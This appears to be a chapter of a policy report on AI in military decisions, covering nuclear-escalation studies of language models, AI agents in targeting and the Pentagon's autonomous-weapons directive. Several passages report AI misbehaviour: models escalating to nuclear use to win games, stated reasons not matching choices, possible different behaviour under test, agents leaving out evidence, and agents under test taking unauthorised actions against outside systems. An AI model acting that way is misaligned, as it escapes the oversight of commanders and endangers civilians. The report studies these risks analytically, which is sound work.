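Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models single questions instead of having them play a long game. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In each escalation scenario, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts across all topics. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

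The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (GLM, another Chinese model) of their escalation answers. Almost all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The models often answered the same prompt differently. All five answers matched for only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%). Some of that difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear choices for three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

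The models advised against acquiring nuclear weapons in nearly every answer, but GLM and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to cooperate with arms-control agreements in around 70% of answers. This may be partly because they could only accept or refuse. When the researchers let them propose something else, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, each time suggesting cooperation with conditions.

### From a game to real advice

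Payne's rules gave a player who cared only about winning good reason to escalate further than the opponent, because territory decided the winner and moved towards whichever side had taken the more forceful action. GPT-5.2 lost games because of its restraint. Payne did not run the tournament with people, who might also have used nuclear weapons under these rules. The 95% figure therefore shows that current models will cross the nuclear threshold in a game that rewards it, but not how often they would recommend this to a government whose own cities were at risk.

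GPT-5.2 took part in both 2026 studies, which makes the effect of the format easier to see. It chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to single questions, but reached 450 or more in 64% of Payne's games. Repetition accounts for some of the gap. If a player has a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, the chance of doing so at least once in 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, is

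1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 28%.

The rest of the gap probably reflects the inclusion of threats and accidents in Payne's count, the scoring, the opponent's own escalation, and the difference between advising a leader and playing one.

The models may also have treated the crises as fiction. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation, while Lamparth and colleagues asked theirs to simulate a wargame. Even without being told, a model could guess that a crisis was invented from countries called Red and Purple and a fixed list of moves. It might then choose what usually happens in war stories or strategy games, where crises tend to get worse. Or it might be more cautious in a test than in real use. The results still have value, but either possibility makes it risky to treat rates from a game as forecasts.

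A real commander could reject a model's advice, ask for another option or never ask about nuclear weapons. None of these experiments measured what people did with the advice, because the models played either alone or separately from the human teams. An AI agent that carried out its own plan would be more like the players in Rivera's game.

Inconsistent answers are a more direct problem for a commander. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, two officers who each ask it once have a 32% chance of getting conflicting advice (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). An officer working alone has no sign that the next answer might be different. A lower temperature would make the answers agree more often but wouldn't make them better. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

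### Whether newer models escalate less

The experiments do not show that escalation declines steadily as models improve. GPT-4 was less violent than GPT-3.5 in Rivera's game, and the 2026 models almost never chose to use nuclear weapons in the benchmark, but models of the same generation reached nuclear levels in nearly all of Payne's games. The scenarios, actions and measures differ too much to combine these results into a trend. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by running current models through Rivera's original game, because Rivera and colleagues published their code.

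Comparisons with people don't show a simple improvement either. Of the three models Lamparth tested, GPT-3.5 was the most confrontational and also the closest to the human teams, while GPT-4o, the newest, was the furthest from them. The study's results were more mixed than Payne's summary of them, which says the models were significantly more aggressive than experts.

The reasoning in Payne's games looks much better than GPT-4-Base's case for a nuclear strike. Claude's predictions of its opponents' moves were off by an average of 85 points on the scale that ran to 1,000. It also learned to use its reputation. At low levels of escalation it did what it had announced 84% of the time, and once a crisis became more serious it usually went further than it had announced. Claude played skilfully, but it used that skill to win by escalating.

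Claude also identified when both sides were driving each other towards war. In one game it wrote that each might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another it described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" but chose a large nuclear campaign, reasoning that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked. It described a similar problem in both games, so its choices differed because of how it weighed the danger against the harm of looking weak.

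A model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its losing position accurately and then did little about it. The models' actions are firmer evidence. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities within 16 turns. All of these models could reason about escalation, but their training and opponents seem to have mattered more than their ability.

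### Six routes to nuclear war

A model that gives a leader bad advice is only one way AI could contribute to a nuclear war. Maas and colleagues describe six, and distinguish intended from unintended escalation. Unintended escalation can be inadvertent, when leaders act on wrong information, or accidental, when people and machines fail without anyone making a proper decision to launch. It can also be catalytic, when a third party provokes a war between two others.

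The last column of the table is an inference from how each of the six routes works, because Maas and colleagues do not sort the routes by the technology they require.

| Route | How it could lead to nuclear war | Technology needed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated nuclear command | AI authorises a launch or draws up targets without proper supervision, and acts on a false alarm | Present technology |
| Pressure on human decisions | Faster conflict, or fear of a rival's fast AI, rushes leaders into a mistake | Present technology |
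| Supporting systems | AI faults in power grids, intelligence computers or weapons transport affect nuclear forces | Present technology |
| False information | Fabricated reports mislead leaders, or help a third party set two rivals against each other | Present technology for fakes; more capable AI to deceive several intelligence sources at once |
| Cyberattack | AI helps someone break into nuclear command, or a state mistakes an attack on conventional forces for one on nuclear forces | Present technology for the mistake; unclear for breaking into nuclear command |
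| A weaker nuclear deterrent | AI finds submarines or other hidden weapons, so a first strike looks more likely to succeed | More capable AI to find most of them; present technology to make a rival afraid |

Automated command needs the least advanced technology. In the late Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system with a few human operators that could launch nuclear weapons semi-automatically if sensors detected an attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Maas and colleagues found little sign that governments want to automate launches today. More capable AI could weaken that reluctance, because the usual objection is that machines make mistakes.

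The route through a weaker deterrent depends most on future progress. Nuclear-armed submarines deter an attack because an enemy cannot expect to destroy them all. Maas and colleagues cite doubts about whether machine learning could reliably recognise targets such as mobile missile launchers, since there are few good images to train it on. But a government may act on what it thinks a rival can find, so even drones that only watch a submarine base could look like preparation for an attack.

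### Decision time and mutual fear

More capable models would probably avoid some of the failures in these experiments. They should contradict themselves less, misread fewer reports and identify proposed strikes that would not achieve their purpose. They could also help leaders detect forged messages. Greater capability would not necessarily reduce time pressure or mutual fear, because these also depend on what the other side can do.

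AI could give leaders more time as well as less. The time a leader has to decide is roughly

decision time = warning time − time to assess the warning − time to send orders.

In a hypothetical case, a country has 20 minutes between the first sign of an attack and its arrival. Staff need 10 minutes to assess the warning and 4 to send orders, which leaves the leader 6 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to 3 minutes, the leader has 13.

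But the rival can use AI too. AI can shorten the planning and preparation that might have given the attack away, though it cannot make an existing missile fly faster. If the warning falls to 12 minutes, the leader has only 5 minutes to decide, one fewer than before either side adopted the software. Maas and colleagues add that AI can have this effect even if it does not work or is not in service. Leaders who believe that a rival can act within minutes may rush their own decision or prepare orders in advance.

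The deadlines in Payne's simulations limited how many turns a losing side had before certain defeat, but did not give the models less time to think. GPT-5.2's behaviour is therefore better evidence of what a player does when waiting means defeat than of what it does when rushed. A human leader in a short crisis could face both problems at once.

Any minutes that AI saves are useful only if someone uses them to check the warning. Petrov distrusted a warning that his system reported as real. A leader who receives a confident assessment after 3 minutes could use the next 7 to look for other evidence, or could decide sooner because the assessment came quickly. More capable models will not determine how leaders use that time, but governments can set rules in advance, such as requiring confirmation from a separate source.

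Mutual fear can make a first strike look sensible even to leaders who would prefer peace. Suppose a country expects to suffer 100 units of damage if its rival attacks first, and 80 if it attacks first itself and the rival retaliates with its surviving weapons. If it only wants to limit its own losses, attacking makes sense when

*p* × 100 > 80,

where *p* is the chance that the rival will attack if the country waits. It would have to be more than 80% sure. If AI helps it to find more of the rival's weapons, so that retaliation would do only 30 units of damage, the threshold falls to 30%. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to expect an attack.

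The example leaves out moral objections, uncertainty about the figures and the chance to negotiate, all of which can restrain leaders. Better judgment would help where *p* is too high because someone has misread an exercise as preparation for war, but not where the rival really has more reason to strike, which an accurate adviser would have to report.

States could lower the danger by making their weapons harder to destroy, or by showing each other that they are not preparing to attack. AI could help with the second by checking satellite images for missiles leaving their bases. But an attacker could use the same images to choose where to aim.

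## AI agents in military planning and targeting

The language models in the simulated crises mostly picked moves from a list that researchers had written. An AI agent usually works out its own steps instead, towards a goal stated in ordinary language, and keeps going until it judges that it has met that goal. In targeting, this means people do less of the thinking, even if a person still approves every strike.

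### From ranking to interpreting

A tool that ranks targets compares records with a pattern that someone defined beforehand. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) contrasts such tools with AI agents, using the example of a commander who suspects during an operation that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage. Older software could raise an alert when a vehicle crossed a line, but only if a programmer had anticipated that condition. The commander could ask an agent which truck was carrying the hostage even if no programmer had anticipated the question. The agent could search every camera feed, find that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and name the most likely truck.

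To reach that result, the agent has to decide for itself that the blue patch is important, which cameras to trust, and when it is sure enough to report. Jovana Davidovic, an ethicist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, groups such choices under four features. An agent has initiative, because it can send a drone for another look or decide when to consult a person. It interprets messy material such as patrol reports. It breaks an order into smaller goals and reorders them as events change. Its memory also affects how it interprets new data, so it might raise the threat rating of a quiet area because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush.

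Staff can use AI without handing over these choices. In an account from the Modern War Institute, a brigade staff used an AI tool to extract the tasks, constraints and deadlines from its division's order, and the staff sent a complete warning order to its battalions within an hour. People still validated the tasks and assumptions, and they could check them against the original order. When an agent picks out a truck for a commander, the commander cannot easily check the camera feeds that the agent ignored.

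Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have progressed with such agents. Her main example is Lattice, software from the American company Anduril that merges data from thousands of sensors, but she found no public evidence that it runs on a language model. Two months after her paper, the Pentagon announced a system much closer to the one she had in mind.

### The Pentagon's Agent Network

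The Pentagon's Agent Network project first appeared in an AI strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026. The memo, from what is now the Department of War (2026), made it one of seven leading projects, covering work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The project launched on 25 June. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's AI office runs the project with the US commands for Europe, the Pacific and Latin America. The contractors include Palantir, which makes Maven, and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents. The first uses include "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled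 Battle Management*.

Officials say that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This still leaves agents much of the work of narrowing down targets. If an agent considers 50 possible targets and shows the commander three, the commander selects the target, but the agent has already ruled out 47. Officials have promised rigorous testing and oversight but have not said publicly who would review the targets an agent rules out. The April 2026 targeting doctrine already anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

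The January memo also puts pressure on the testing. It tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning a poor match between what a system does and what people want from it. The memo makes deployment speed one criterion for judging projects, asks for new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

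Agents are already common in the Pentagon's ordinary work. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026), citing Breaking Defense, reports that staff built more than 100,000 of them in five weeks after a Google tool for making agents became available in March. Their known uses are mostly tasks such as drafting reports and analysing images, and they are separate from Agent Network. But they show how quickly the number of agents can outgrow supervision. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence official said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

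US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, also used agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access early in the Iran campaign, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). Another of the command's AI tools summarised a day's movements in about 15 seconds, which an official said used to take four or five hours of staff time. Nobody outside the command has confirmed the saving. Errors in a summary of cargo flights are also easier to correct than errors in a summary of the evidence for a strike.

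### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic starts from the principle that people must exercise judgment over the use of force, which most governments and scholars accept, at least in words. As a minimum, she proposes that human judgment must be a key part of an ordinary explanation of why a strike happened. She does not try to settle exactly what the principle requires beyond that.

Her next premise is that the explanation for a strike usually lies in the intelligence. An army hits one building and spares another because of the data its staff collected, the reports they believed and how they put these together. If an agent does this work, the agent's choices explain the strike. Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot meet the requirement for human judgment if they use such agents to combine data, analyse intelligence or manage battles in lethal operations. She limits this conclusion to agents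 built on language models, and accepts that some other uses of agents may be compatible with human control.

Davidovic argues that an AI system can lead a commander into a mistake by leaving out information, even though the commander makes the final decision. She compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene of a murder and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person. Although the prosecutor made the decision, anyone investigating the mistake would look at what the officer left out.

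She also considers the judgment that developers exercise when they build and test an agent. In her view, when an agent sets its own smaller goals and revises them from memory, its behavior ends up too far from the developers' intentions to be explained by them. She also thinks agents take too many steps for people to monitor in real time, so monitoring them would require another AI system that does some interpreting of its own.

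Simple arithmetic supports her doubts about monitoring. Suppose an agent sets aside 10,000 reports in a day and ten of them matter. The chance that an officer who reads *n* of them at random finds at least one of the ten is roughly

1 − (1 − *n* ÷ 10,000)^10.

Reading 100 reports gives the officer about a 10% chance of finding an important one that the agent left out. A 95% chance would take about 2,600 reports, which defeats the purpose of having the agent. Staff could instead plant reports they know are important and count how many the agent passes on. They could then estimate how often it leaves out something important, but not identify which real report is missing today.

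Davidovic's minimum standard is the weaker part of the argument. The strike on the school in Minab would probably meet it, since the best available explanation is that people left an outdated classification in a database. An agent that noticed the playground and removed the school from the list would have saved the children, even though the agent's choice, rather than a person's, would explain the outcome. The standard therefore suits people who want human judgment so that someone is responsible. People who want it mainly for safety could reasonably accept an agent if someone can show that it makes fewer fatal mistakes.

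She offers governments two options. One is to ban language-model agents from these tasks, which she considers unrealistic because armed forces are already investing in the agents and other industries use them for similar work. The other is to stop treating human judgment as the main safeguard where it can have little effect. Governments would develop new tests, including tests of people and agents working together, and require safeguards such as fixed rules that no language model interprets. Where they still wanted human judgment, they would limit how far removed from the outcome it could be.

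The second course is more practical, but if governments stopped requiring human judgment before the new tests exist, they would lose a weak safeguard and have nothing to replace it.

### Commanders already delegate to people

No commander reads all the raw intelligence. Staff officers decide what is reliable and what deserves the commander's attention, and Western armed forces encourage such delegation. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes *mission command*, under which a leader sets out the purpose, acceptable risk and desired result, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. The idea goes back to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy. The paper argues that "meaningful human control" assumes simple machines and an operator who micromanages them, and proposes replacing it with "meaningful human command" as machines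 become more autonomous.

This is a good reply to part of Davidovic's case. If distance from the evidence were enough to rule out agents, it would also rule out staff officers. Her police officer is also human, so the example shows that whoever selects the evidence shapes the decision, not that a machine would select it worse. But when a commander relies on an intelligence officer's judgment, a person still made it. Whether an agent can replace that officer depends on what else the officer provides.

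When an AI agent does a subordinate officer's work, there is no subordinate to hold responsible for its mistakes. Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer who runs agents at home as a hobby, argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026) that commanders should treat agents as subordinates, but he accepts that responsibility does not pass down to them. An army can punish or retrain an officer, but an agent has no career to lose, so he concludes that the commander must bear all the responsibility. This is clear in law, but a commander who answers for thousands of choices that nobody reviewed can do little to prevent the bad ones. Nichols would start with intelligence and cyber operations and hold off on physical force, so his proposal gives limited support to using agents in targeting.

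A person's abilities are also easier to judge than an AI agent's. An officer who plans a division's movements well can almost certainly read a map. Nichols cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An agent's success at hard tasks is therefore weaker evidence that it can do easy ones than a human subordinate's would be.

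Nichols adds that copies of an agent can fail together. If three analysts each overlook a given warning 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three overlook it 0.1% of the time. Three copies of a model with the same error rate that always make the same mistakes would all overlook it 10% of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because officers share training and databases, and the models in the nuclear benchmark often gave different answers to the same prompt.

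Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) emphasise motivation in *AI Command and Staff*, writing that good staff officers "own" a problem because they know that soldiers' lives depend on their work. At a US Army War College wargame in July 2025, they saw what can happen without that sense of ownership. A team asked a system running GPT-4o for a plan and built on its answer, which ignored resource limits. Half an hour later the players realised the plan was flawed, but one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay."

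In another exercise that month, students drafted a response to a Chinese cyberattack without mentioning Taiwan. The model's output omitted it too, but the lead facilitator noticed. Wilcox and Metcalf treat this as a failure of AI, but the students made the same omission, so the exercise is not evidence that people generally do better. It does show the value of having someone who knows the subject well enough to notice what is missing. Both exercises used an older model that answered prompts, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

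AI agents could leave militaries with fewer officers who can check a plan or make one themselves. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that smaller staffs supported by agents produce better options faster than large traditional ones. It also expects people to verify the agents' recommendations and take over if networks fail. Officers learn to do both through work that the agents would do instead, which is the problem Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation".

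The Army's cyber command is testing the comparison between AI agents and human staff. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that people check all of the agents' work and decide step by step what the agents may do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He also said that no agent had yet strayed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

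This is a sensible way to start, but an agent with a clean record may still break its limits occasionally. If it did so in 0.3% of tasks, it would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a violation. At 10,000 tasks a day, the same rate would mean 30 violations a day. Eubank did not give the number of tasks. The same command is also responsible for a separate project whose agents "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

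### Unauthorised actions during tests

AI developers reported in 2026 that agents under test had taken unauthorised actions against real outside systems. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to have the same weaknesses as other AI. This is more likely because the Pentagon wants the newest commercial models within 30 days. Its agents could run on the same models that developers had been testing, or on close relatives, and the military would have little time to run its own tests.

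An agent's stated purpose is poor evidence of what it can do. Officials say that Agent Network does not strike targets, but whether it could depends on its permissions. It might only be able to read a database, or it might also be able to change entries, redirect a drone and send orders to other systems. An agent that can only read may still mislead a commander, but it cannot launch anything. The Pentagon has not published Agent Network's permissions.

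However, the reports do not show that a military agent would attack someone without approval. The incidents involved computer systems, and a strike normally needs weapons and crews that an agent may have no way to direct. A few incidents in developers' tests also do not give a failure rate for a headquarters, where the tasks and safeguards are different. The military has the advantage of being able to keep agents on closed networks, but an enemy will try to deceive the agents and staff will be in a hurry.

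### What agents add to the older problems

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that agents create control failures not seen in older military automation. But much of what worries Davidovic has a precedent. The Patriot crew in 2003 and, reportedly, officers in Gaza also trusted a machine's selection without looking at the evidence behind it.

Engineers had fixed in advance the criteria that the Patriot missile system used to identify threats, so the crew could have learned them and the board of inquiry could examine them afterwards. An AI agent, however, may change what it treats as suspicious during an operation because of something in its memory, and may not make the same change when investigators repeat the test. A commander who uses an agent may also not know how it interpreted an order.

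More capable agents should misread fewer orders and leave out fewer important details. They might also be better at recognising when to ask questions. But commanders would give them broader goals and longer tasks, so people would see a smaller share of the choices behind each recommendation. People would still be responsible for any deaths, because even a more capable agent cannot be held accountable for them.

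Nichols proposes that units preserve the model version, the orders, the tasks that agents gave one another and every human intervention. He says the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes systems that are not weapons, so this rule would have to come from elsewhere. For targeting, the record would also need to include the agent's memory and the evidence it set aside. An investigator could then establish what evidence the commander never saw, even if nobody could be certain why the agent had left it out.

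## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons, covers how the armed forces design, test, approve and use weapons that can find or attack targets with some independence. Officials wrote it before the Pentagon was building AI agents to help commanders choose targets, and in June 2026 the White House ordered an update. The directive's history helps show whether a rule written for one generation of military systems can govern the next.

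### From 2012 to the 2026 rewrite

The Pentagon issued the first version of the directive on 21 November 2012, when few rules on such weapons existed anywhere. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it aimed to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The Arms Control Association considered it groundbreaking just for setting policies on testing, assessing and using autonomous weapons. The directive also introduced the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

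The directive had its first major update in January 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The update created a working group to help senior officials review weapons. DoD ManTech, a defence manufacturing programme, quoted an official who called it "a clarification, not a major change". Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official and a co-author of the aircraft-identification experiment on automation bias, said the approval requirements had not changed. The update replaced "human operator" with "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the glossary defines an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the department had not radically changed its policy, and thought this inadequate given the ethical, legal and security risks.

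President Donald Trump ordered the current rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. He gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required a review every year after that. The order put the directive, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* calls relatively obscure, at the centre of an argument in Washington about AI and bombing.

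As of 2 December 2026, no updated text appeared to be public. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because Trump told it to issue an update but did not require it to publish one. The Pentagon also approved its April targeting doctrine without disclosing it, and the only public edition dates from 2018, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Until a new directive is published, outsiders can judge American policy only by the existing version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

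### How the directive sorts weapons

The directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. If an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, the weapon is *operator-supervised*, but it is still autonomous. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. One particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is not, so a drone ordered to hunt for such tanks is autonomous.

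A weapon's category can depend on how people use it. A missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile fits that description much less well if the crew fires it into an area full of other vehicles.

Autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials unless they fall under an exemption. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they attack equipment, such as missiles, to defend a base or a crewed vehicle against an attack that is too fast or too large for people to handle. They are also exempt when they similarly defend uncrewed vehicles. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment are exempt too. Semi-autonomous weapons never need this approval.

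The directive applies only to the US armed forces. The table shows how it would probably classify American versions of systems from earlier cases.

| System | Probable category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finishes an attack on a truck its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that flies to a petrol station and picks something to hit | Autonomous | Yes |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base from missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
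| Maven, when it ranks targets for staff | Probably not a weapon system | No |
| AI agent that attacks an enemy's computer network | Cyber capability | No |

The exemption for base defence makes sense because missiles arrive quickly and nobody is aboard them. But the exemption is based on a weapon's intended targets, and the Patriot killed three airmen in 2003 by hitting friendly aircraft instead. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's standards for testing and training, so the exemption removes only the extra check by senior officials.

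### Senior review and testing

Weapons that need the review go through it twice, once before formal development begins and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

Before development, the officials mainly check designs and plans. The design must let people exercise appropriate judgment, keep attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and account for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before the weapon enters service, they need evidence that it works this way with trained crews. They must also confirm that lawyers have completed their review and that somebody will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, its data or its use.

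Any of these officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. But the waiver clause does not cover the separate section on testing, so a weapon that skips senior review should still be tested.

The directive requires testers to try weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area must break it off or get input from its operator. If engineers change the software, they must retest it to make sure the change has not weakened important safety features. They must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour.

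The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so a weapon doesn't have to be free of errors. It gives no figure for an acceptable level and leaves the thresholds to the under secretary for research. This is sensible for a policy that covers everything from interceptors to drones, but it means nobody can tell from the directive alone how safe a given weapon has to be.

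### The standard of human judgment

The directive's central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment", but its glossary does not define the phrase. Other passages partly explain it. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's display, see what state the weapon is in, and know how to switch its functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment.

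There is a good reason not to define the standard more tightly. A crew defending a ship from missiles has seconds to decide, while staff planning to bomb a building may have days, so a single rule would be either impossible for the crew to follow or too lax for the staff. But an undefined standard is hard to violate. The American directive sets no time limit, so the Israeli officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name would not have broken one.

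The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the standard more concrete in its version of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and take manual control if something fails. Systems would also have to record the data and logic behind each target selection. The bill would write the existing review process into law.

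These are mostly features of the machine. An officer could have a working stop button, a good display and a complete log, and still approve hundreds of targets without reading about any of them. Investigators could at least discover this afterwards from the log. A proposal in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) addresses the problem more directly. Its "temporal minimum", presumably a minimum time for a person to decide, would make semi-autonomous operation the default and fully autonomous attack an exception for particular missions.

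### Software that recommends targets

The directive applies only to weapon systems, and it excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. It covers software inside a weapon that finds possible targets and shows them to the operator. It probably doesn't cover a separate program that assembles targets from databases, as Maven does. Two programs could therefore make the same recommendation under different rules, because one is part of a weapon and the other runs in a headquarters.

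The directive's exclusion of cyber systems matters more as AI agents improve. An agent that breaks into an enemy's network may choose its own route and what to attack, which is close to what the directive means by selecting and engaging targets. Because of the exclusion, the Army's project for agents that operate with minimal human oversight would not need the directive's senior review.

CSIS has proposed treating target-selection software as a weapon system. If the Pentagon did so, Maven would have to meet the directive's standards for testing, displays and training. The training requirement could have helped before the Minab strike. It obliges the armed services to make sure commanders understand a system's limitations, and some staff reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence, which it did not do.

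However, the proposal would not automatically subject Maven to senior review. The directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to perform functions that include "cuing potential targets to operators" and ranking targets that an operator has selected. Maven would therefore probably be classified as a semi-autonomous weapon, which is exempt from senior review. To require that review, the Pentagon would also have to narrow the exemption.

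It would also need to decide which programs count as targeting software. Maps, weather forecasts and document summaries all influence strikes, and reviewing every program that produces them would overwhelm the reviewers. A 2024 bill offers a workable limit. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation AWARE Act One Pager* (2024), from Senator Welch's office, the bill would cover decision-support systems that "directly support weapons or targeting systems", and the Pentagon would list them with their risk assessments in a ledger, made public as far as possible.

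In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by the law and policy site Just Security, Tan (2026) argued that tighter definitions would be enough. For example, the directive defines target selection as identifying a target or a specific group of targets "for engagement". It is unclear whether an AI agent that draws up a commander's shortlist has done part of the selecting, but one added sentence could settle this.

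Definitions are of limited use, though, because they determine only which rules apply, not what those rules require. A Just Security survey of the bills in Congress points out that autonomous weapons are only one category of military AI that may affect civilians. Even a perfect definition of an autonomous weapon would not help people put at risk by other kinds of system.

### The argument over speed

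In NSPM-11, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI and argued that competitors were using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the yearly reviews as a way to keep up with rapid progress. Some supporters of stronger rules also welcomed an update. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the memorandum favourably.

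Slow approval can cost lives, because soldiers who wait months for permission to use a defence against drones are exposed to drones in the meantime. In autumn 2026 Hegseth issued a memo that *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described as an attempt to reform historically lengthy approval processes. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk, reuse earlier approvals and test results where relevant, and generally finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need.

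An official who refuses a request under the memo must write down the reasons and send them to a task force, and an applicant who waits more than 30 days must notify the defence secretary's office. These steps should expose officials who stall for no good reason. They also make approving a request easier than refusing it. That is tolerable for a system that shoots at small drones over a base, where the danger of waiting is obvious and the target is a machine, but it would be a poor model for approving weapons that choose human targets.

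Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has raised concerns about a hurried revision of the directive, and the schedule lends them some support. More than ten years separated the first two versions, while NSPM-11 allowed 90 days for the next. It also set a deadline of 120 days for standard methods of testing AI in national security, so the new directive was due a month before the methods that its testing rules would rely on. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objected to the substance, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

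The update must be consistent with the policy section of NSPM-11, which covers faster adoption, reliable systems, accountability and civil liberties but does not mention human judgment over the use of force. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to drop that standard. If a new text becomes public, the first thing to check is whether it keeps the requirement for human judgment.

### The GAO's review of ten projects

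A rule also depends on people to apply it. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon follows its guidelines on responsible AI. It surveyed ten officials involved in ten AI projects, whose purposes included identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment.

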